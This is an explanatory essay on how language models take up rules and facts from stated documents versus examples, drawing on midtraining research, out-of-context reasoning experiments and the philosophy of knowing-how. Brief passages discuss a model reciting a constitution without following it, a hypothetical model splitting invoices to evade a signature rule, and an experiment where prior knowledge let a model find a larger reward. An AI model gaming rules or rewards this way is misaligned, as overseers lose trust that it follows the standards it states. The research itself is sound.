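# Whether foundation models internalise what they are told, and how that differs from learning it from examples

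## How a language model can be told something

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do the AI agents that write software or answer email for companies. "Foundation model" is a wider term for any large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, whether it works with text, images or sound. Most research on how foundation models take up information is about language models.

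People who build or use these models often need to tell them things, such as a fact that changed last week or a company's procedure for paying its bills. They can state the information in words, or they can train the model on many examples that reflect it without stating it. Whether the choice makes much difference is an important question because some AI companies now write long documents about how their models should behave and train the models on them.

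### Prediction, weights and the prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. The software around the model then picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the computation again, so the answer comes out one token at a time.

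The computation takes place in a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, these strengths are the model's weights, and training adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes. A small model has a few billion weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

For language models the mistakes are bad forecasts of text. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) describes next-token prediction as the dominant way to train them, established by models like GPT-3. The model forecasts each token of a document from the tokens before it, and an algorithm shifts the weights so as to reduce the quantity

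L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for all the weights. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum; if it gave 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. The formula has no term for truth, or for usefulness. A document changes the weights so that its own words become likelier after similar words, and whatever else the model gains from the document comes as a by-product.

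After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but the prompt changes from one use to the next. The prompt is the text the model receives before it responds. It may include standing instructions from the company that runs the service, the user's question, pasted documents and earlier turns of the conversation.

A model can hold information in its weights, which are shaped by training and used in every conversation, or in the prompt, which contains the text of a single conversation. Most current models have an "attention" mechanism that lets the computation draw on relevant earlier tokens, so a sentence in the prompt is available word for word in each forward pass, but only until the conversation ends. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a document the company wrote for its model Claude and uses in training, lists among Claude's differences from humans that it "can lack persistent memory".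 Products with a memory feature generally save notes and insert them into a later prompt.

The model's own output also joins the sequence, and developers use this to improve reasoning by having the model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought immediately answered "sugar cube" and then justified the answer line by line. A model with one checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. Each written step becomes input to later forward passes, so the model doesn't have to reach the answer in one go.

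### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages and can introduce information at any of them. Most companies publish few details, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence of training stages.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, academic papers and other material. This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In the next stage, midtraining, the developers trained Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. A further stage then taught the model to handle long inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens.

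The remaining stages train the base model to answer requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset is a set of example conversations, and the model learns to predict the assistant's side. Olmo 3 was then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and the algorithm makes similar answers more probable. For the 32-billion-weight version that writes out its reasoning, the stages up to and including training on long inputs took about 47 days, and the later stages took about nine. Most of the information about the world in a model's weights therefore comes from documents it was trained on before it was trained to converse.

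"Midtraining" has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out. The paper uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining data even included some instructions and written-out reasoning. Research on rules and values uses the word more narrowly, to mean training on chosen documents after pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way. Its documents contain no conversations between a user and an assistant, and they expose the model to facts, rules or motivations intended to affect its behaviour later.

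### One rule, four routes

A hypothetical firm requires two signatures on every invoice above 500 and wants the language model that prepares its payments to follow this rule.

**A sentence in the prompt.** The firm writes "Invoices above 500 need two signatures" at the top of every prompt. The model receives the rule alongside the invoice, but its weights do not change, so the rule has no effect once the sentence is removed. The firm can correct the rule in seconds, but it has to send it every time. Sending a whole handbook of rules takes much more computation, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the length of the text.

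**Documents in training.** The firm has another model write thousands of documents that treat the rule as an established fact, such as a page of the staff handbook, an email correcting a new clerk, an auditor's letter and a trade-press article on the firm's controls. It then trains its own model to predict them. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning when they apply it to an already trained model. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes midtraining on such documents as mechanically equivalent, though with different training objectives. Baines and colleagues started from a short specification of the fact, rule or motivation, generated documents of many types for many audiences, and mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary training text. Their corpora ranged from one million to one billion tokens. The model receives the rule as a proposition, repeatedly and in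 different wordings, but only during training. Afterwards, the prompt contains only an invoice. If the model has kept the rule, it is stored in the weights, where no one can simply look it up.

The format of the training text seems to matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude on documents about its constitution and, for comparison, on the same content rewritten as a user's question and the assistant's reply. The models trained on documents did better on tests of factual recall. The researchers explain this by saying that a model picks up most true information from documents during pretraining, whereas chat data mostly shapes how it uses that information. A model trained on chats about the signature rule might conclude that the rule is true, or that the assistant tends to make things up about invoices. This explanation is reasonable,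 but it is a conjecture.

**An edit to the weights.** The firm can also change the weights without training the model on anything about invoices. Some methods compute a small alteration to existing weights so that a question about a chosen subject gets a new answer. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) adds weights instead. It relies on an adapter, a compact correction that leaves the original weights alone: where a layer of the model used a table of weights W, it now uses

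W′ = W + BA

with B and A two thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds almost 17 million numbers, and an adapter of width 8 adds about 65,000. Researchers often train adapters in ordinary fine-tuning too. The novelty of *Doc-to-LoRA* is a second network that takes in a text once and directly outputs the numbers for B and A. Its developers trained this second network beforehand, on other texts, to reproduce the effect of a slower procedure in which a model learns to answer without a text as it would have answered with the text in front of it. Given the firm's handbook, it would produce a handbook adapter. The payment model never receives the rule as text; it just has extra weights, and the information resides in those. Take the adapter off and the information goes with it. *Doc-to-LoRA* describes the process as internalisation, by which it means that the model can later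 access the information, and it tests this with question answering. That is a weaker condition than using the rule wherever it applies.

**Examples that follow the rule.** Finally, the firm can fine-tune the model on ten thousand of its invoice records. For example, invoices for 120 and 480 went out with one signature, and invoices for 515 and 2,300 went out with two. The records show only what the firm did and never mention a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the model's drafts resemble the records. Reinforcement learning would provide even less information, only a higher score for drafts with the right number of signatures.

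What a model learns from examples depends on which examples it sees. If no invoice fell between 480 and 515, the records fit a two-signature threshold of 490 as well as one of 500. If all the large invoices came from foreign suppliers, the records also fit a rule that foreign suppliers need two signatures. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy experiment on this problem, using chats in which an assistant prefers certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. The preferences fit a liking for affordable things as well as a liking for American ones, and a sentence giving the reason for them would have settled which was meant. But a sentence stating the invoice rule omits much of what the records contain, such as where the second signature goes on the form and what a clerk does when the second signatory is on holiday.

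Real training mixes these routes. According to Anthropic's post *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the constitution at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate more training data, including material that explains it and conversations where it might be relevant. A single document can mix the routes too. An email in which a clerk sends back an invoice for 730 because it has one signature both states the rule and shows somebody following it. The texts that Baines and colleagues generated about their rules included many such demonstrations by default, so they had to remove these for the rules in question to find out what description could do alone. Their rules came from a fictional seven-clause charter for dispatching trading ships, chosen partly so that nothing the model had learned in pretraining could interfere. The midtraining documents covered all seven clauses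 and the later fine-tuning examples covered five, which left two held-out rules that appeared only in the documents.

### Reasoning that appears in no text

If a rule is stored in the weights, the model has to connect it with the invoice in the prompt. It can do this with or without writing out the steps. Owain Evans, a researcher at Truthful AI, illustrates the difference in a short primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), by asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model may write that Swift was born in 1989, that the 1989 prize went to Camilo José Cela, and that the answer is therefore Cela. Both facts came from the weights, but once the model has written "1989", the year is part of the text, and later forward passes can use it like anything else in the prompt.

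If the user demands an immediate answer, the model might output only "Camilo José Cela" and leave out the step through 1989. Evans calls it out-of-context reasoning when a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't appear in the preceding text. He presumes that the model combined the two facts within the forward pass. It might instead have memorised the answer, and he grants that one often cannot be sure, so researchers look for questions that no one is likely to have written down before.

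Other researchers emphasise where the facts come from. Wang, Engels and Clive-Griffin, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, describe a fine-tuned model that combines observations scattered through its training data, even though those observations don't appear in the prompt or the chain of thought. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* studies relations such as a < b and b < c, where the model is given the premises only in training and then has to judge whether a < c. Combining these conditions gives a strict definition of out-of-context reasoning, in which the model reaches a conclusion from information it learned in training, and neither the source text nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the output.

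After the firm has trained its model on documents about the signature rule, someone asks the model to prepare an invoice for 730. The model might write that invoices above 500 need two signatures and that 730 is above 500, then add two signature lines. In that case, it has recalled the rule from its weights and written out the rest of its reasoning. It might also add the two lines without comment, having made the connection out of context. Either result would satisfy the firm. But the model might recite the rule perfectly whenever someone asks for it, yet include only one signature line when nobody mentions signatures. Kutasov and colleagues name this as a key risk of training on documents, since a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it.

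## What it means for knowledge to be explicit, implicit or internalised

If a model recites the signature rule but then prepares an invoice for 730 with a single signature line, it has learned something from its training documents, but it is hard to say whether it knows the rule. Philosophers and psychologists argued about people in the same position long before language models existed. They often used the words "explicit" and "implicit", which conflate two distinctions.

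Knowledge can be classified by how the learner got it and by how the learner holds it afterwards, in particular whether the learner can report it, use it, or both. A handbook states a rule, while a stack of old invoices only gives examples of it. People can often say what they learned from books and only do what they learned by practice, but there are exceptions. A driver who read in a manual that she should check her blind spot may do so for years without thinking about it, and a cashier who has handled enough forged notes may be able to write down how to recognise them.

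The signature rule could end up in any of six positions, depending on whether the firm trains the model on documents that state the rule or on records that follow it without stating it.

| | Reportable but not used | Used but not reportable | Reportable and used |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated in documents** | The model gives the rule correctly when someone asks for it, but puts one signature line on the invoice for 730. | The model puts two lines on the invoice for 730, but answers that it knows of no signature rule. | The model puts two lines on the invoice and can explain that amounts above 500 need them. |
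| **Exemplified in records** | The model answers that the firm's large invoices get two signatures, but puts one line on its own draft for 730. | The model's drafts match the firm's practice on both sides of 500, but it cannot name a threshold. | The model's drafts match the firm's practice, and it names 500 as the threshold although no record mentions one. |

Researchers have trained models that can describe habits they learned only from examples, so a model that works out the threshold from records may be able to name it.

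Evidence from people suggests that the ability to use knowledge can be separate from the ability to report it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* discusses HM, a patient who could form no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery, but who got better over ten trials at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. Many writers have concluded that skill and factual knowledge belong to separate systems in the brain. Others point out that HM kept the skill but not the instructions, so he could not do the task on purpose until someone explained it again at the start of every trial.

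### Learning a grammar that nobody states

The psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the term "implicit learning" in 1967, in a report on experiments with artificial grammars. Such a grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow, and any path from the entrance to the exit spells a legal string. A very small one might require a T, then any number of S's, then an X, so that TX and TSSX are legal and TXS is not. In the usual procedure, people try to memorise a set of legal strings and then sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) followed this procedure in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*. According to *Implicit Learning*, a history of the field by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues, the original result was surprising because participants became sensitive to the structure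 of the grammar, seemingly without being aware of it.

On the standard view, as Abrams and Reber (1988) describe it, an implicit process is one in which the learner acquires knowledge unconsciously and automatically, and the resulting knowledge is abstract and follows rules. The claim about rules is separate from the first, and it was soon challenged. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, proposed that participants simply remember which pairs of letters they have seen. In the small grammar above, someone who remembers TS, SS, SX and TX will reject TXS because XS is new, without knowing the grammar. The same person should struggle with SSX, where every pair is familiar but the string starts in the wrong place. When Perruchet and Pacteau gave people strings with valid pairs in invalid positions, their judgments were extremely poor, although still better than chance.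 In another experiment, the pairs that people could recognise were enough to account for their scores on the standard test. Dienes and colleagues likewise found that people's judgments of isolated parts of strings could account for how they classified whole ones.

So good performance on new cases does not show that a learner has the rule, even when the cases follow one. A payment model trained on records could get most drafts right by combining remembered amounts and suppliers, without learning the rule. Reportability is also an unreliable test, because the result depends on how one asks. Perruchet and Pacteau used a recognition test, and a person who cannot describe any grammar may still easily recognise a pair of letters.

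Dienes and Josef Perner later gave "implicit" a more exact meaning in a theory published in 1999. On their account, knowing is an attitude towards a true proposition that ascribes a property to some individual. A mind can represent some of these elements and leave the rest implied. A clerk who sees a large invoice and leaves room for a second signature may represent only the property "two signatures". Her knowledge becomes more explicit if she also represents that this particular invoice needs them, then that this is a fact, and finally that she knows it. In *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, Dienes and Perner say that maximally explicit knowledge goes naturally with consciousness, on the theory that a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought about being in it.

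Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) objected that Dienes and Perner's theory inadvertently leaves implicit knowledge with no effects. Another commentary, *Implicit versus explicit* (1999), argued that the theory does not explain how implicit and explicit learning differ. On this view, the theory describes how people hold knowledge but leaves open how they acquired it. The theory is also hard to apply to language models, because there is no agreed way to check whether a model represents itself as knowing something. "Reportable" is a weaker criterion, which requires only that the model give the information in answer to a suitable question and implies nothing about consciousness.

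### Why a rule does not apply itself

None of this explains how someone could have a rule ready to recite and still fail to act on it. The classic treatment of that problem is a joke by Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue that the philosophy journal *Mind* printed in 1895. Carroll used a step from Euclid, but the signature rule serves as well:

- (A) Invoices above 500 need two signatures.
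- (B) This invoice is above 500.
- (Z) This invoice needs two signatures.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, then asks why anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. Achilles then needs a statement D, and then E. Some months later, the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come. Each statement Achilles adds is another premise from which someone still has to infer Z, which the Tortoise never does.

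In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle took this to be a fact about intelligence in general. He imagined a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The bad player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. One might object that he doesn't "really" know the maxims, and that he would play well if he thought of the right one at the right moment. Ryle replied that a stupid player is unlikely to think of it then, and that even if he did, he might not see that it fitted the position or how to apply it.

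Ryle's target was the view that knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts, which philosophers now call intellectualism. His main argument against it has four premises, in roughly the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it:

1. Whoever performs an action uses knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To use one's knowledge of a proposition, one must first consider the proposition.
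4. Considering a proposition is itself an action.

Suppose a clerk prepares an invoice. The first three premises imply that she must consider a proposition, such as the signature rule. The fourth implies that considering it is a further action, so she must know how to do that too, which means knowing and considering another proposition, and so on without end. She would never get to the invoice, but clerks do prepare invoices, so at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected the second. He concluded that knowing a rule is itself a kind of knowing how, which shows in what people do. In his view, people follow rules before they state them, and they state them by looking at what skilled people already do.

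### The intellectualist reply

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the second premise in 2001 and argued against the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they followed the philosopher Carl Ginet in holding that the first premise is true only of intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. The regress then requires every act of considering a proposition to be intentional too, which seems false. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without setting out to contemplate it. Ginet also denied the third premise. People leaving a room turn the doorknob because they know it opens the door, and they needn't formulate that proposition.

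This does seem to stop the regress in its original form, but a later version, which the encyclopedia credits to Weatherson (2017), is harder to stop. Someone can be intelligent or stupid in which of the maxims they know they apply to a situation, even when they don't choose it deliberately. If intelligent performance always draws on knowing how, and knowing how is always knowledge of propositions, we again have to explain what selects the right proposition. Intellectualists answer that such a performance may only be evidence of knowing how, without having been guided by it. But the later version is closer to the position of a language model, which does not deliberately decide to look for a signature rule when an invoice arrives.

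Stanley and Williamson also offered a positive account, based partly on grammar. "Mary knows how to play the piano" looks like "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper is surely a matter of knowing facts. On their account, a person knows how to do something if there is some way of doing it that she knows is a way for her to do it. An obvious objection is that a beginner can watch a swimmer, correctly believe an instructor who says "that is a way you could swim too", and still be unable to swim. Intellectualists usually reply that the beginner has the right proposition in the wrong form, and that knowing how requires thinking of the method under a "practical mode of presentation". Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this does not solve the problem. Other critics find the notion obscure, or suspect that it assumes the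 skill it should explain.

Carlotta Pavese has tried to make practical representations less obscure by comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task into operations that the machine can already carry out, so anyone who represents swimming this way can perform each part of it. She makes the idea clearer but also concedes a good deal to Ryle, because a description that the learner cannot execute no longer counts as the relevant kind of knowledge.

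Ryle would expect a learner that has read the signature rule a thousand times, but never seen anyone follow it, to be able to recite the rule. He would expect it to produce correct invoices only if it already knew how to compare amounts, fill in forms and apply a general sentence to a particular case. In his view, further sentences would not supply a missing skill, but exercises with correction might. He did think that maxims help people who are still learning, alongside examples and practice.

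An intellectualist can be more optimistic about learning from text, since people do learn how to do things from manuals. The learner should succeed if it takes from the text a method whose steps it can carry out. If it fails, it is missing a proposition or holds one in a form that doesn't guide action. On Stanley and Williamson's version, a learner could even fail at the task and still know how to do it, because they thought a ski instructor could know how to perform a stunt without being able to do it.

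Both sides can therefore account for a model that recites the rule but breaks it and for one that reads the rule and follows it, so experiments on language models are unlikely to settle their dispute. They do agree that the effect of a stated rule depends on what the learner could do before reading it. A language model is usually given a new rule after pretraining on vast amounts of text in which people state rules, follow them and argue about exceptions, so it is far from a novice. A result from one model may not hold for another that could do less to begin with.

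### Knowledge and belief in a language model

Researchers on language models have mostly used "knowledge" in a much weaker sense. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a common test, which is whether a model correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model may answer Berlin here and Hamburg when the sentence is worded differently. The paper takes five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and works out what each would require of a language model.

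Their starting point is belief. A model believes a proposition p if it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives, for example "two signatures" compared with "one" or "three". They then define a stronger notion, belief+, which has three conditions:

- the model believes p;
- for every q such that p ⇒ q, the model believes q;
- there is no q such that the model believes q and q ⇒ ¬p.

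The first of the five definitions equates knowledge with true belief+. The second requires a true belief with a justification, such as a rationale that the model can provide. The third counts whatever is in the model's "knowledge bank", if it has one. The fourth requires that the model hold a true belief only because it aims at the truth, which nobody yet knows how to test. On the fifth, which is pragmatic, a model knows p if believing p at least probably helps it make correct predictions about relevant matters. When Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions.

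Belief+ is too demanding to be a practical standard, because no person believes every consequence of what they believe. The signature rule, for example, implies that an invoice for 501 needs two signatures, that one for 502 does too, and so on indefinitely. The pragmatic definition is more workable because it requires only the relevant consequences. Some studies that edit a model's weights already use a similar test. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi to a new team, they check whether the model also changes the league he plays in and the country where he lives.

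Even the pragmatic definition doesn't quite fit this problem. All five define knowing that something is the case, and Fierro and colleagues leave aside knowing how to do something. A model could meet most of the definitions by answering questions, without ever preparing an invoice. Knowledge also has to be true, but experimenters often teach models things that aren't, such as the fictional shipping charter that Baines and colleagues used. And some rules are neither true nor false. Ryle remarked that nobody can affirm or deny a recipe, and the same applies to an instruction such as "get two signatures", although "the firm requires two signatures" is a fact about the firm.

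On a dispositional view of belief that the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from Robert Stalnaker, to believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. The believer need not be able to say p, or even think it. The encyclopedia gives the example of ball players who shift their gaze ahead of a flying ball to catch it, but sincerely believe that they watch the ball the whole time. On the dispositional view, there is a sense in which they also believe, correctly, that their way of tracking the ball works.

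The mention of desires makes rules a harder case. A clerk who wants to steal from the firm might split a false invoice for 730 into two invoices for 365, so that each needs only one signature. His belief that the firm has the signature rule guides his actions, but he isn't following the rule. Using the information that a rule exists is different from treating the rule as a standard for one's own conduct, and a test for one may not detect the other.

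### A working definition of "internalise"

Ryle came close to the notion needed here at the end of his address. Someone may have memorised the distance from Oxford to Henley as part of a list, and yet be unable to work out how far Oxford is from Nettlebed when told how far Nettlebed lies from Henley. Such a person has what Ryle called "museum-possession" of the fact, as opposed to "workshop-possession". The same idea, adapted to models, gives a definition:

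*A model has internalised a piece of information to the extent that the information shapes its answers and actions wherever it is relevant, without a reminder in the prompt.*

The definition applies whether or not the information is true, and whether the model got it from statements or from examples. Internalisation is also a matter of degree, since a model may use a rule when handling invoices but overlook it in an email about invoices. Reciting the rule when asked is one of many ways to use it.

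The information must also shape what the model does. A model that puts two signature lines on every invoice will never break the rule, but the threshold doesn't affect its drafts. To check for this, one could train two copies of a model, one on a threshold of 500 and the other on 800, and give both an invoice for 650. If the threshold shapes what they write, their drafts should differ.

Under this definition, a model that recites the rule but breaks it may have failed in one of two ways. If its drafts would be the same whatever threshold the documents gave, it has internalised the rule very little. If it splits invoices to stay under 500, it has internalised the fact that the firm has such a rule, but not the rule as a standard for its own conduct. Counting missing signatures would not distinguish the two failures, but they need different remedies, because more documents about the threshold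 might help the first model but would give the second no new information.

A model can internalise a rule to a considerable degree without being able to state it, as the ball players have internalised a way of catching. Researchers can find out which rule it follows, or whether it relies on remembered cases instead, only by testing it on new cases where these possibilities would lead to different answers. SSX distinguishes a person who knows the small grammar from one who remembers pairs of letters in the same way.

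A model that follows the rule only when the rule is in the prompt has not internalised it. It can apply a stated rule to an invoice, which is the general ability the Tortoise lacked, and training must have put that ability in its weights. But the signature rule itself is only in the prompt. In practice the line is less sharp, because reminders vary in strength. A prompt might quote the rule, mention the staff handbook, ask the model to check the signatures, or contain only an invoice for 730. A model that adds the second line once the handbook is mentioned must have the rule somewhere in its weights, but it has internalised the rule less fully than a model that needs only the invoice.

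## Reciting a stated fact and acting on it

Made-up facts suit an experiment better than the signature rule, because a language model might put two signature lines on a large invoice simply because of its pretraining data.

### Seven invented chatbots

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) made up seven chatbots and gave each a habit. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. Kakapo picks out the name in the user's text, Narwhal labels the text's sentiment, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest".

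The researchers fine-tuned language models on descriptions of these habits, with no examples of the seven chatbots' responses. They then gave each model a prompt that named one of the chatbots, without describing it, and asked a question. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. If it answered an English question in German when the prompt named Pangolin, it would have connected the name with a description from its training. The habits were easy enough for the models because they had seen plenty of German and antonyms in pretraining.

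The first attempt used the largest version of GPT-3 and 300 identical copies of each one-sentence description. After training, the model answered at most 6% of the test questions in the right way, compared with 2% before. Five passes through the data gave worse results than one. The researchers attributed even the small gain to noise in the automatic scoring of one task.

They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin") and checked by hand that no rewrite contained an example of the habit. Training on paraphrases instead of copies raised accuracy to 17%. They also tried adding demonstrations, which showed three other chatbots behaving as the training data described, so that the model could learn that such descriptions predict behaviour. Demonstrations without paraphrases did not help. With both, the largest GPT-3 reached 42% on the best of seven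 prompt wordings and 5% on the worst.

Scores varied widely between the chatbots. On the second-best wording, where the average was 37%, the model scored 100% as Quokka, about 70% as Raccoon, 60% as Aardvark, about 10% as Kakapo and as Narwhal, and zero as Pangolin and Albatross. Quokka barely tests whether the model can act on a description, because its description contains the whole answer and the model only has to repeat it. Without Quokka, the average is about 25%.

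Despite the zero for Pangolin, GPT-3 could sometimes act on that description. In a harder version of the experiment, the prompt mentioned only the company that made Pangolin, without naming Pangolin itself. With one particular wording, GPT-3 models answered most of those questions in German. Whether a description affects a model's answers can evidently depend on the prompt.

Larger models did better in both the GPT-3 family and Meta's LLaMA family. The smallest GPT-3 model scored 10% on the wording where the largest scored 37%. Part of this difference arose because the smaller models were worse at the tasks themselves, since they also did worse when the prompt included the description.

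Berglund and colleagues found the clearest evidence of a gap between recall and use when they separately tested whether the models could recall what each chatbot does, using 50 prompts that had not appeared in training. Given enough data, the smallest models recalled the descriptions about as well as the largest. More data did much less to improve the models' ability to act on the descriptions. A small model could therefore describe Pangolin as answering in German and still answer in English when the prompt named Pangolin.

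A description that a model rarely acts on can still affect what it learns later. In one experiment, researchers took a LLaMA model that had learned the descriptions and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The prompt asked in English for a film review and did not mention German. The model received up to one point for a positive review and ten points for answering in German. After 500 training steps, it answered in German 88% of the time. A second model, whose earlier training had left out the descriptions of Pangolin, never found the larger reward. The description had made German likely enough for the first model to try it, and the reward then reinforced those answers.

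### A hundred thousand invented people

Berglund and colleagues left open why paraphrases help. The reason is hard to find with a model like GPT-3, because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what it was trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, one each on the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

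After this pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. The model had already been trained on everyone's biography, and fine-tuning had taught it what the questions meant, so it only had to retrieve the right facts from its weights.

When each person had a single biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. A model more than five times larger also failed after seeing every biography 1,350 times. Giving each person five differently worded biographies, still in the fixed order, raised accuracy to 41%. Shuffling the same six sentences into five different orders instead raised it to 70%, so changing the order helped more than changing the words.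 Five biographies that differed in both wording and order raised it to 96.6%.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out what had changed inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, here a person's employer, from the numbers inside the model as it processes a particular token. If the probe succeeds at that token, those numbers encode the employer in a form that is easy to read out.

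In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe's accuracy at predicting the employer was only about 2% until the token immediately before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe could almost always predict the employer from the person's name, before the text had mentioned any of the six facts. The researchers also ran a probe on the name without the biography, and its accuracy closely tracked how well the model answered questions.

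Next-token prediction may explain these results. In a biography with a fixed order, the employer always comes after the name, birth date, birth city, university and subject, so the model can use any of them to predict it. There were 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 possible birth cities, so fewer than one person in a hundred shared both with anybody else, and the two together identified Anya almost as well as her name did. A model could therefore learn that whoever was born on that date in Princeton works for Meta. This link predicts the employer in her biography, but it doesn't help with a question that gives only her name.

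Repeating the same text strengthens whatever link the model has already found, so the fact stays tied to that text. If the sentences come in several orders, the employer sometimes follows the birth city and sometimes comes first. Only the name precedes the employer every time, so only the link between the two always improves the prediction, and the model learns to tie the fact to the person.

The results for birth dates support this account. In the fixed-order biographies, the birth date came directly after the name, and the model correctly answered 33% of the questions about it, far more than its average of 9.7%.

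### Learning by rote

Other results from Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers don't have to reword every fact many times before a model can use it. In one experiment, they mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, alongside everyone's biographies, instead of saving them for later. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, although each person had only one biography. They compare this to studying to pass a test, because the model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies.

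In another experiment, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, while the original people still had only one. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Probes showed that the model now tied these people's attributes more directly to their names. It had apparently learned from the celebrities how to store a biography and applied the same method to everyone. The extra text had to resemble the original biographies. When the researchers replaced the celebrities with a general collection of text, the model's English improved but it still struggled to answer the questions.

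Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on invented pairs of names, such as a man called Gene Finley and his mother, Cody Ross. They put the same meaningless symbol between the two names each time. After reading 100 such pairs for each of five relations, 20 times over, the model correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about the pairs. They then fine-tuned it for a single pass on half of the pairs, using one ordinary wording, and its accuracy rose to 76%, averaged over ten wordings it had not seen in training.

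For pairs of books and authors, training on one pair in one wording for eight passes was enough to reach about 75% on new wordings. More rote learning beforehand also helped. Fine-tuning on half of the pairs gave 35% on new wordings after three passes of rote learning, and 98% after 20. All eight models that Wu and colleagues tested, which had 1 billion to 14 billion weights, improved substantially after the second stage.

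So a model can learn a fact in one fixed form and retrieve it in another. This is probably because these training texts contained almost nothing except the two names, so the model had no birth date or university to rely on and had to tie the second name to the first. These models had also been trained on a great deal of varied text before the experiment, which may have helped them in the way the celebrities helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models. Retrieval seems to depend on the model tying the fact to the right entity, and variety is a reliable way to achieve this but not the only one.

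This does not explain why the repeated chatbot descriptions failed. GPT-3 had also been trained on varied text about almost everything before it was trained on the descriptions of Pangolin, and each description was a single sentence with the name close to the habit. Perhaps too little of the earlier text resembled one-line descriptions of chatbots. It may also matter that Allen-Zhu and Li, and Wu and colleagues, asked their models to answer questions about a fact, whereas Berglund and colleagues asked theirs to act on it. A model may easily retrieve a fact in answer to a direct question but fail to retrieve it without one.

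### Simple operations on a well-stored fact

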